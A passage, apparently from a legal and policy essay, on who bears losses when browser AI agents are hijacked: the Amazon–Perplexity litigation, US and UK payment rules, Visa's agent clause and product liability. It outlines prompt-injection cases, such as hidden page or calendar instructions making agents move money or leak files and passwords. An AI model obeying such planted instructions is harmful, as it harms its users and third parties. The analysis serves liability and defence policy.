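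The ruling supports the view that the user decides, since it treats the agent's visit as the user's own. But because the court ruled on who had entered the account, it didn't reach the harder question of whether a customer's permission overrides a site's refusal. In *Power Ventures*, the judges had assumed that the company gained access and considered only whether it had permission. Smith distinguished that case without overruling it. He also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other kinds of lawsuit for its agent's actions, and whether the answer would change if the company exercised more control over the agent.

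The reasoning fits a hijacked agent less well than an agent shopping on the user's instructions. Perplexity had argued that its agent has no intent "apart from what the user directs it to do", but in a prompt injection someone else directs the agent. A court that treats the user as having opened the mailbox might still hesitate to find that the user sent the files to a thief.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360 reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

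*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, relying on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". At the time, Comet was not subject to the injunction, and no court had ruled on the new contract claims.

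Smith noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with its own customers. This complicates the view that users decide by accepting the agent company's terms, because they have a contract with the site as well. OpenAI requires users to have permission to use any account they give an agent for purchases, and Anthropic has them guarantee that they hold the rights needed for the agent's actions. Someone who sends such an agent to a shop that forbids it may therefore break their agreements with both the shop and the agent company.

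### Banks and employers

Banks commonly forbid customers to share their passwords and security codes. An agent in a logged-in session doesn't need the password, so a rule that covers only passwords may not apply to it, but a rule against letting anyone else use the account might. Whether using an agent breaks a bank's terms therefore depends on their wording. OpenAI warns that third-party terms may also apply to an agent's transactions, which leaves the user to work this out.

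The agent companies set similar rules for their own accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to share login details or make an account available to anyone else. Anthropic also prohibits people from using its services "through a bot, script, or otherwise", unless they use its paid developer interface or have its explicit permission. A customer who used Comet to tidy up old conversations in a Claude account would probably be breaking that rule. So even a company that sells agents doesn't treat its customers' permission as enough when the agent belongs to someone else.

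Employers have a simpler claim to decide. A work mailbox contains documents belonging to the employer and secrets belonging to its clients, and an employee can't accept a risk for them. In December 2025 analysts at Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies, recommended that clients block AI browsers for now. An employer can also control the agent through the account used to run it. Under Anthropic's terms, if a person signs up with a work email address, that account may be linked to the employer's, and an administrator can then monitor it.

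These refusals override the user's judgement, but they protect people whom the user's consent can't cover. The client who emailed a lawyer about a divorce hasn't accepted an agent company's terms. If the lawyer's firm bans browser agents, the client gets some protection without asking. A client whose lawyer works alone has no such protection unless the lawyer thinks to provide it.

### Security and competition

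Sites may have reasons besides security for keeping agents out. According to Jones Day, Perplexity replied to the lawsuit that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and its attempts to sell customers more. Amazon launched its own agent products in 2025. It also complained in court that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, which is not a security concern. It made a similar objection to Muse, saying that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages.

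The appeals court found Amazon's evidence on security weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had since dealt with them. Smith accepted that the agent might create some danger, but he thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

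The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, joined Mozilla and three other organisations in a brief supporting Perplexity. The court adopted the description of how Comet works from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026). Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, so it has its own reasons to oppose letting websites decide which browsers can access them.

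Some of Amazon's complaints deserve more weight. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords and that anything a user shares goes into secure storage. If a site can't tell agents from customers, it will be harder to notice when an attacker has taken over many agents at once. But sites can also easily block an agent that identifies itself, whatever their reasons.

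The dispute stems from a disagreement about what an agent resembles. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout without asking the shop's permission. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared Muse to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The customer alone can decide to use an agent if it is a kind of browser, but the shop can reasonably expect a say if the agent is a separate business placing orders for customers. Comet has features of both, since it runs on the customer's computer but receives instructions from Perplexity's servers.

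One way to test a site's motives is to ask whether it would admit a safer agent. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, arguing that businesses have the right to decide whether to participate. Amazon would apparently object just as much to an agent that resisted every attack. A bank would have a better case for refusing agents if it had to refund customers after a theft.

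## The view that whoever pays for a loss should set the limit

A bank that has to refund a theft has good reason to prevent the next one. It can hold a payment to a new recipient, ask the customer to confirm it on a phone, or refuse agents altogether. People who take this view want the law to settle who pays for losses, and they expect whoever pays to work out how much risk is worth taking. They don't think anyone needs to write an acceptance criterion for browser agents.

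The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the idea its best-known form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to charge a loss to the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, whom lawyers now call the least-cost avoider.

Suppose 100,000 people use a browser agent in their bank accounts, and thieves take $1,000 each from 100 of them every year, for a total loss of $100,000. The agent company could add a check that costs $30,000 a year and stops 80 of the thefts. If the company has to pay for thefts, it will add the check, because its yearly bill falls from $100,000 to $50,000. It won't spend another $40,000 to stop the last 20 thefts, which cost only $20,000. The company has then set the acceptable level of risk at 20 thefts a year, without a regulator naming a figure.

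If the users pay instead, each loses an average of $1 a year. Hardly anyone will switch products or watch every click to save a dollar, so the company has little reason to add the check.

The least-cost avoider can be hard to identify. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. For prompt injection, the agent company has a strong claim to be that party, since it sees the attacks and can retrain the model. A bank can still stop a payment after the agent has failed. Users can keep the agent out of their bank accounts, but they can't see a hidden instruction. But payment law mostly divides losses between the bank and the customer, with very little about the agent company.

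### Cash machines and chip cards

The best evidence for this view comes from disputes over cash machine withdrawals. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, compared British and American banks in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) and *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund it unless it could prove the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks could usually insist that their systems were sound and leave the customer to prove otherwise, which was close to impossible.

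John Munden, a British police officer, complained about withdrawals he said he hadn't made. His bank denied that its systems could be at fault, and in 1994 a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996, after the bank had refused to let defence experts examine its systems.

Anderson concluded that British banks grew careless because complaints cost them so little, and that fraud then spread. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud, because they spent the money on measures that worked. Many of the thefts he studied had mundane causes that banks could do something about but customers couldn't, such as dishonest staff and cards stolen from the post.

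The two banking systems differed in other ways too, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap came from the liability rules. But a later change in the United States points in the same direction. In October 2015 the card networks moved the cost of counterfeit cards used in shops to either the shop or the card's issuer, depending on which had not adopted chip technology. Counterfeit fraud fell sharply at shops that installed chip readers, but criminals also moved online, where a chip gives no protection.

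### Bank transfers under Regulation E

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rule that implements it, Regulation E, govern electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including transfers and debit card payments. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the payment.

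The consumer's share of an unauthorised loss depends mainly on how fast the consumer reports it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out three levels for a lost or stolen "access device", which means a card, code or other way into the account:

- A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft pays at most $50.
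- A consumer who takes longer pays at most $500, provided the report comes within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the first theft.
- A consumer who misses the 60 days has no limit on losses after that point, until the bank hears about the problem.

Suppose a consumer learns on Monday that someone stole their debit card. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the consumer calls the bank on Friday. The bank may charge the consumer $500, made up of $50 from the first theft and $450 from the second. To charge the $450, it must show that a timely report would have prevented the second theft. If no access device was lost or stolen, a consumer who reports within the 60 days pays nothing.

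A customer's carelessness doesn't change these amounts. Benton, who works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains that a bank can't charge a customer more for writing the PIN on the card. A bank also can't raise the limits by contract. A bank that bans browser agents in its terms therefore can't use the ban to make a customer pay more for a transfer that the law counts as unauthorised.

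A transfer by an agent may not count as unauthorised. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives an access device to someone else is responsible for that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even when that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given. Someone who lends a brother a debit card to buy groceries can't ask the bank for a refund if he buys a television. But the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it got the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery.

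The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* considers the matter largely settled between customers and banks. On its reading, customers who give an agent their login or card details bear the cost of what it does with them, just as if they had given the details to a person. The main exceptions are a bank that had notice to stop or that broke its own security procedures. Banks themselves are less sure. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for American retail banks, calls the rule's application to AI agents "unclear, at best" and asks what happens when an attacker takes over an agent. (The paper also says that the rule on lent access doesn't apply when the consumer benefits from the transaction. This is backwards, since a transfer that benefits the consumer isn't unauthorised in the first place.)

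Goodwin's reading works well for an agent that makes a mistake. If a user tells an agent to book a flight and it picks one with an impossible connection, the user still gave it the power to buy flights. The Ninth Circuit's view of Perplexity's agent as the customer's tool leads to the same result, because if the agent is only a tool, the customer made the bad booking.

The reading works less well for a hijacked agent. The customer gave the agent access, but a thief decided to move the money and chose where to send it. The thief is much like someone who takes remote control of a customer's laptop while the bank's page is open. The rule on access obtained by fraud fits better, but not exactly, because the thief deceived the agent rather than the customer and never obtained a card or code.

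There is further doubt when an agent works in a browser that is already logged in, because the user, unlike one who types a bank password into the agent, may never have given it a credential. A court could still call the open session a "means of access". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation E, had issued no guidance on AI agents by November 2026.

### Credit cards under Regulation Z

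The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a credit cardholder's share of an unauthorised charge to $50, however late the cardholder reports it. Under the official commentary, the cardholder owes nothing if a thief orders something online using only the details printed on the card. The card networks also promise that customers will pay nothing for fraud, with some exclusions.

But Regulation Z protects the cardholder only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers what reasonably goes with that permission, such as paying for delivery as well as the goods. Apparent authority depends on whether the cardholder's own conduct made the person using the card look authorised to the seller.

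In 1991 a federal appeals court applied this last test to Towers World Airways. A pilot had charged $89,025 of fuel to the company's card for flights that Towers had not agreed to cover. The court held Towers responsible because giving the pilot the card had made him look entitled to buy fuel. An AI agent resembles that pilot when it overspends in a shop its user sent it to. Goodwin thinks the test "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

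A hijacked agent may also look authorised to the shop, which sees a logged-in customer paying with a saved card. But an ordinary card thief looks like the customer too, and this alone doesn't make the customer liable. The cardholder must have done something to create the appearance of authority. Connecting the agent might count, but it seems hard to argue that the cardholder thereby vouched for whoever later hijacked it.

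Credit card customers can also dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, even if they authorised it. Goodwin points out that the merchant usually bears this loss, and that customers who simply dislike what an agent bought will be tempted to describe it as a delivery problem. The merchant probably had less chance than anyone else to prevent the agent's mistake.

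### A $1,000 theft

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to pay a bill, and a hidden instruction on the biller's page makes the agent send $1,000 to a thief. The user notices and calls the bank the next day. The table shows how much the user would lose if the money left by bank transfer, if the thief bought something with a saved credit card, and if an equivalent sum were lost in Britain.

| Rules | How a bank or court might see the payment | The user's loss |
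|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | The user gave the agent access, and it exceeded its authority | $1,000 |
| Regulation E | The thief obtained an access device by fraud | Up to $50 |
| Regulation E | The thief made the transfer without obtaining an access device | Nothing |
| Regulation Z | The agent had implied or apparent authority | $1,000 |
| Regulation Z | Nobody with authority used the card | Nothing, or up to $50 |
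| UK rules | The user did not consent to the payment | Nothing, or up to £35 |
| UK rules | The user consented, or was grossly negligent | The whole sum, unless the rules on scams apply |

Under each set of rules, reporting a payment promptly limits the user's loss only if the payment counts as unauthorised. The better reading is that a hijacked payment is unauthorised, since the user neither wanted it nor gained from it. The bank would then pay for nearly all of the loss. But users can't rely on this reading while a large law firm tells its clients that the law favours the opposite one.

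Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It may keep up to £35 if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated means of payment, but not if the customer couldn't have noticed the problem beforehand. Few customers could notice a hidden instruction. A customer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can bear the whole loss. Nobody yet knows whether a British court would consider it grossly negligent to leave an agent unsupervised in a bank account after the agent's maker had warned against it.

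British banks also have to ask for a second proof of identity before many payments. If the user approved the thief's payment on a phone without reading the details, the bank would have a good argument that the user consented. But since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to refund many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, less an excess of up to £100. Those rules are meant for cases in which a fraudster deceives a person, whereas here the fraudster deceived a program and the person only failed to notice.

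All these outcomes depend on what the parties can prove. An American bank must prove authorisation, but its records would show the customer's usual computer and a valid login. The agent company probably holds the only record of the hidden instruction. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same problem in shopping, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

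### Visa's rules for agent platforms

Card networks write their own rules in addition to the law, and Visa's now mention agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the company's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. The requirements are in section 4.1.23 of the 24 October edition of the rules. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a firm that helps merchants fight disputed charges, goes through them clause by clause.

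Clause 4.1.23.10 makes a cardholder responsible for any actions that an "Agentic Payment Provider" takes, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to the wording quoted in the TinyFish newsletter's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. The provider, in turn, must get the cardholder's consent and verify the cardholder's identity before it stores card details or acts on an instruction. It must buy only according to criteria that the cardholder set and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider.

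If a hidden instruction took over an agent, the agent would no longer be following the cardholder's criteria, so its provider would seem to be in breach of Visa's rules. The cardholder would still be responsible for "any actions", and neither Chargeflow nor TinyFish mentions an exception for hijacking. By Calabresi's test, the cardholder is close to the worst party to bear the loss, because they can do less about the attack than Visa, the bank or the provider.

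But the clause probably doesn't apply to a browser agent that uses a saved card. Visa's rules are written for providers that have joined its programme. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, they require identity checks under Visa's own specifications and payment with a provisioned token, which is a substitute for the real card number. Visa gives developers a tool for enrolling agent providers in its token system. A browser agent needs none of this to click "buy" in a shop where the user has saved a card. The shop charges that card, and the purchase looks like any other.

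Purchases through one company's products could therefore come under different rules. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for some American subscribers. It pays with tokens and requires the user to approve each payment with a face scan or similar check. A purchase through the Wallet with a Visa card might well come under the agent clause, while the same purchase through OpenAI's browser agent with a saved Visa card probably would not. The choice could affect who pays for a theft, though few users would expect this.

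Visa describes its rules as governing "the participation of our financial institution clients", so even where the clause applies, it binds banks and reaches cardholders mainly through the banks' card agreements. Those agreements can't make a customer pay more than federal law allows for an unauthorised charge. A bank might still cite the clause as evidence that the customer had authorised the agent in advance, or use it to narrow the networks' promise of zero liability, which goes further than the law requires.

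Visa's technical work reflects better on the network. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were completing real purchases at participating European merchants. According to FBT Gibbons, an agent using Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol proves to the shop that Visa has approved it, and the system rejects payments outside the limits the customer set. Google's payment protocol uses signed records of what the user wanted and what is in the basket, partly to stop a prompt injection from altering the order. Companies that will have to handle the disputes have a reason to build such protections. They are incomplete, because a thief's purchase can fall within the user's limits, and they don't help with agents that shop through ordinary web pages.

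An agent could also avoid the card networks by using new systems that let software pay with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency. One such system, Coinbase's x402, settles payments immediately and gives the payer no right to reverse them. FBT Gibbons concludes that neither Regulation E's protection nor the card networks' dispute process applies to these payments. If an agent chooses this route because the fees are lower, its user saves perhaps a few cents but loses the chance of a refund.

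### Business accounts and the *Patco* case

Regulation E protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover a small firm whose agent sends money to a thief. Most business transfers fall under state laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in much the same form. Under these laws, the firm and its bank can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is "commercially reasonable" and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm generally bears the loss, even from a transfer that nobody at the firm approved.

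A federal appeals court examined what counts as reasonable in *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012). Over about a week in May 2009, thieves used stolen login details to send $588,851 from the account of Patco, a family building firm in Maine. The bank blocked or recovered part of the money, leaving Patco with a loss of about $345,000.

The bank had bought a decent security system and used it badly. The system could ask extra security questions for unusual payments, but the bank had set it to ask them for every payment above $1. Patco's staff typed the answers so often that a program recording keystrokes could easily capture them. The system also gave the thieves' transfers very high risk scores, but nobody at the bank looked at the scores or called Patco. The court held that the bank's security procedure as a whole was not commercially reasonable. It sent the case back to the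 lower court to decide what duties Patco had, and the bank later settled by repaying the missing money with interest.

The reasoning in *Patco* comes close to Calabresi's idea, since the bank could have prevented the loss with a phone call. If a hijacked agent emptied a firm's account, a password and an open session would prove little about who wanted the payment. If the amount, recipient or timing was unusual, a court applying the same reasoning could ask why the bank didn't check with a person through a channel the agent couldn't use.

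A business can also be the one that should have taken more care. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), another federal appeals court ruled for the bank after thieves sent $440,000 abroad from a customer's account. The customer had turned down the bank's offer of a system that required two employees to approve each payment. A firm that rejects the same safeguard so that its agent can pay bills alone would probably lose too.

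One drawback of the test is that it does not set the acceptable level of risk in advance. Patco lost in the trial court and won on appeal more than three years after the theft. Banks learned from the decision that they should read their own alerts, but the court did not say how many thefts a reasonable system may let through.

### Proposals to change who pays

Few people in this debate want to leave these rules unchanged. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new laws are unlikely soon and may be unnecessary, and would prefer private network rules that bind agent developers and merchants as well as banks. The card networks' zero-liability policies are a precedent. The networks adopted them voluntarily because they wanted nervous customers to use cards, and networks that want people to trust agents might do the same.

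Visa's clause on cardholder responsibility is a reason to doubt this view. Customers don't take part when a network writes its rules, and the members can settle a dispute over who pays most quickly by agreeing that the customer does. The banks would also gain from rules that make agent developers share the cost. Their association worries that customers will call their banks whenever an agent goes wrong, since technology companies have historically offered little customer service.

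The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in March 2026 to update Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed. It argued that rules meant for humans would slow the adoption of agents. By Chargeflow's account, the proposal covers only approved agents, so its value depends on who approves them. If only agents enrolled with a card network qualify, the position of a browser agent in a logged-in bank account would remain uncertain.

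Britain may change its law sooner. On 14 July 2026 the Treasury opened a consultation on whether agent payments require new rules on consent, security checks and who pays. It closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November. British rules already put most unauthorised losses on the payment provider, so the main question is when a customer's general instruction to an agent counts as consent to a particular payment.

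None of these proposals clearly makes the agent company pay, though it is often the party best able to prevent the attack. PYMNTS reported that a New York enforcement attorney went further at a banking conference in November 2026, saying that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. One way to do this would be for the bank to refund the customer quickly and then recover the money from the agent company. The customer would deal with only one firm, and the company that can retrain the model would have a financial reason to do so. Today a bank has no obvious way to recover the money, because it usually has no contract with the agent company. The customer does, but that contract may cap the claim at about $100.

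A bank that must pay for losses and cannot recover the money could sensibly refuse all agents, including ones that most customers would find well worth the risk. It would pay for every theft but gain little when an agent saves a customer an hour. Goodwin already mentions that banks could reduce their exposure by restricting agents' use of bank-issued credentials. Calabresi's theory works best when the party that pays also has a stake in the benefits, which for browser agents again favors making the company that sells the agent pay.

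The payment processor Worldpay's *Agentic Commerce Liability Is Still Being Written* describes the division of losses among merchants, card issuers and agent platforms as largely unresolved, except in cases of straightforward fraud. The theory depends on whoever pays for a loss having the full incentive to prevent it. While the division remains unresolved, none of these parties has that incentive, because each can hope that another will pay.

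### Leaked messages

Payment law can make someone responsible for a theft because a stolen payment has an amount, a date and an account to refund, none of which a leaked inbox has. If a hijacked agent sends a thief $1,000 and a folder of private emails, the bank may have to return the $1,000. No comparable rule requires anyone to pay a fixed sum for the emails, and a payment could not make them private again.

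Some privacy laws do put a price on lost data. After certain breaches, California lets people claim a set amount each, originally between $100 and $750, if they can show that a business failed to take reasonable care of their information. The claim covers only particular kinds of personal information, such as identity numbers and medical details, which leaves out most of what people write to their friends. The Consumer Bankers Association also notes that federal financial privacy rules may not cover agent developers that aren't financial companies, even though an agent may see a customer's full transaction history.

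The user may not be the one who suffers most, either. If an agent leaked a client's divorce papers from a lawyer's inbox, the client couldn't turn to a bank for reimbursement and would probably have to sue, perhaps arguing under product liability law that the agent was defective.

This gap could affect what attackers go after. When chips made it harder to use counterfeit cards in shops, criminals moved online. If banks have to refund stolen payments and get better at blocking them, attackers will have more reason to steal messages, and the companies that could prevent that theft will have less money at stake than the banks.

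## The view that courts should decide through product liability

The client whose divorce papers leaked from a lawyer's inbox could try suing under product liability law, which makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for injuries it causes. People who didn't buy the product can usually sue too. Florida's supreme court, for example, extended this protection to bystanders in 1976, in a case against the machinery maker Caterpillar. Claims often rely on strict liability, under which the injured person has to prove a defect but not that the company was careless.

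Supporters of this view want courts to decide how much risk is acceptable by ruling on individual injuries. A court can look at one attack, the defences that were running, what the agent did and what a different design would have cost, so it doesn't need an acceptance criterion in advance. Because courts compare a product with designs that were feasible when the company sold it, the standard rises as engineers find better designs. An official cap on attack success rates would need revision whenever the test became too easy, as Anthropic's first test did.

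Courts can also obtain evidence that other outsiders can't. The injured person's lawyers could demand the company's internal test results, any unpublished limit it had set for itself and the emails in which staff discussed removing a confirmation step. A jury with no stake in the product could then decide whether the convenience was worth the danger. Bhardwaj (2026) similarly argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold chatbot makers responsible for real-world harm.

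There seems to be no reported lawsuit yet by anyone harmed by a hijacked browser agent. The nearest case is Amazon's suit against Perplexity. Amazon warned in its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, that agents in password-protected accounts put its customers at risk, but it sued to keep Perplexity's Comet browser out of its store, not to recover a customer's loss. Anyone predicting how courts would treat a hijacking has to reason from cases about other products.

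### The American tests for a defect

American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965) and the Third Restatement's volume on products (1998) conflict on some points that matter here, and states differ in which they follow.

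Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, rely on this test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

The consumer expectations test seems to suit cases where an agent is hijacked. Someone who asks an agent to write an out-of-office reply doesn't expect it to resign on their behalf because of instructions hidden in a stranger's email. The company could answer that few people have a settled idea of how well an agent should resist such instructions. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car behaved in a crash, California's supreme court limited the test to designs that jurors can judge from everyday experience. A user would reply that jurors don't need an expert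 to explain why an assistant shouldn't take orders from strangers.

For more technical designs, courts usually weigh risk against utility. A design is defective under the Third Restatement (reproduced in a 2014 course text from NYU Law) if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission leaves the product "not reasonably safe". *Restatement Third, Torts* calls this by far the volume's most controversial provision, because the claimant must usually show that a safer design was available at the time of sale. California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

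One alternative design for a browser agent would start it logged out of every account, so that a hidden instruction couldn't make it empty a mailbox the user hadn't logged in to. If logged-out operation is only the default, users can still log in whenever a task calls for it, so a company would have a weak argument that this is a different and much less useful product. The injured person must also show that the alternative would have prevented this particular injury, and someone who wanted help with email would have logged in to the mailbox anyway. The default would be more likely to have prevented the injury if an instruction on one site had sent the agent into an unrelated account.

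Blocking categories of sites has a similar limit. Anthropic kept its 2025 pilot away from financial sites, so a competitor would struggle to argue that such blocking is impractical. Blocking banks would stop an agent from making a transfer on a bank's site, with little inconvenience to a user who only wanted help with shopping. It wouldn't prevent an email leak unless the company also blocked mail sites, and then the agent would lose one of its main uses.

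Mandatory confirmation could have prevented either kind of loss, and some evidence suggests it is practical. The confirmation step Wang and colleagues tested barely slowed the agents. By default, Anthropic's pilot asked users before making purchases, so an injured person could present the company's earlier product as the safer design. Anthropic would answer that its newer models resist attacks far better and that people stop reading confirmation requests when they see too many.

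The result may depend on how broad a check the injured person proposes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a million users and hijackings leak 2,000 inboxes a year, each causing $10,000 of harm, for a total of $20 million. If the agent asks for approval before every email, ten times a day at five seconds each, users spend about 5 million hours a year answering. At $10 an hour, that costs $50 million, more than all the harm. If it asks only before sending attachments or forwarding mail to a new address, perhaps once every two weeks, the cost falls to about $360,000. If this narrower check stopped half the leaks, it would prevent $10 million of harm. Juries rarely do such sums, but the example shows why a good lawyer would propose the narrow check.

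An injured person has an easier case if the company has already built the safer setting. Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs found that malicious calendar invitations could make Perplexity's Comet hand over local files and passwords stored in 1Password. According to the OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), patches followed, but some vulnerabilities remained because of default configurations. If a thief had used one of the remaining vulnerabilities against a customer, Perplexity would have had to explain why it hadn't made the safer configuration the default.

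Some people object to juries removing such choices from the market. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) discusses personal autonomy and consumer choice as interests that can sometimes outweigh safety, since some people want cheaper but more dangerous products. A user who likes an agent that never asks before acting could fairly object if one victim's lawsuit led the company to withdraw it from everyone.

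A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. Users of browser agents can reasonably argue this, because the companies describe prompt injection in their announcements but not in the terms users accept. Many courts don't require an injured person to specify what a better warning would have said. But under Florida law, someone who never read the warning or already knew of the danger can't blame the injury on the warning's wording.

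Open Casebook's *Products Liability* notes that warnings cost very little to add, so omitting one can easily look negligent, but that too many warnings can confuse people or teach them to ignore warnings altogether. A company that lost a case over its warning could simply add another paragraph to it, and attackers might go on hijacking its agents just as often.

### Unavoidable danger and the limits of warnings

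An agent company is likely to argue in court that nobody knows how to make an agent immune to prompt injection. Comment k, an official note to section 402A, has a rule for products of this kind. LSU Law's *Comment k* (2002) reproduces the text, which concerns "unavoidably unsafe products" that nobody can make safe for ordinary use "in the present state of human knowledge". Its main example is Pasteur's rabies treatment, which could have terrible side effects but protected against a disease that was always fatal. Such a product isn't defective if the manufacturer prepares it properly and supplies proper directions and warnings.

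A company could argue that a good warning satisfies its duty, citing David C's view that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. If a court agreed, the user would bear the remaining risk.

The comparison with the rabies vaccine is poor because people took the vaccine to avoid dying of rabies, while most people use a browser agent to save time. Although nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a hidden instruction, the company decides whether the model may send mail or move money without asking the user. In Arkansas, as Bates and Jackson (2023) explain, a manufacturer relying on comment k must show that no feasible alternative design would serve the product's purpose at less risk. The defence would fail there if a confirmation step would have prevented the theft without defeating the product's purpose.

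Courts have mostly applied comment k to drugs and medical devices, and its scope remains unclear even there. In *Generic Product Risks*, Page reviewed the debates behind section 402A and found comment k too ambiguous to help much in deciding when strict liability should apply to dangers in a product's design.

The Restatements also conflict over whether a warning is enough when the company could make the product safer. Under comment j to section 402A, a seller may assume that people read and follow a warning, and a product that is safe when they do so isn't defective. *Remove Child Before Washing* contrasts this with comment l in the Third Restatement, which requires a manufacturer to adopt a safer design if it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of risk. Warnings are normally enough only if no safer design is reasonable.

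OpenAI's advice to stay logged out of unneeded accounts could help or hurt the company, depending on which comment a court followed. Under comment j, OpenAI could argue that the account would have been safe if the user had followed the advice. Under comment l, the injured person could argue that OpenAI knew of a safer way to run its product and should have made it the default. Comment l seems the better rule for prompt injection, because a warning can't help a user notice text that an attacker has hidden. It also roughly limits the risk a company may leave to its users to what no reasonable design would remove.

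### Obstacles to an American claim

The first obstacle is that strict liability applies to products, and AI companies often describe what they sell as a service. The leading ruling on this point for AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her teenage son, who had become attached to them, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss her product claims. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not to the extent that they concerned ideas and expressions in the chatbots' messages. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) interprets the decision as extending reasoning from social media cases to AI systems.

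A claim over a hijacked browser agent fits this distinction better than Garcia's did. The user would complain that the agent sent their files away, and the agent's permissions and confirmation steps are plainly parts of its design. Judge Conway also cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver, and the court treated the app as a product.

*Garcia* was only a preliminary ruling, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the court declined to extend strict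 product liability to social media. A user in the same position could still sue an agent company, but would have to prove that it was careless.

Courts may soon say more about how product liability applies to chatbots. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve coordinated cases in San Francisco in which plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for psychological harm and suicides. In a Florida federal court, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. State legislators could also settle whether chatbots are products. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a proposal that would impose strict liability on chatbot providers.

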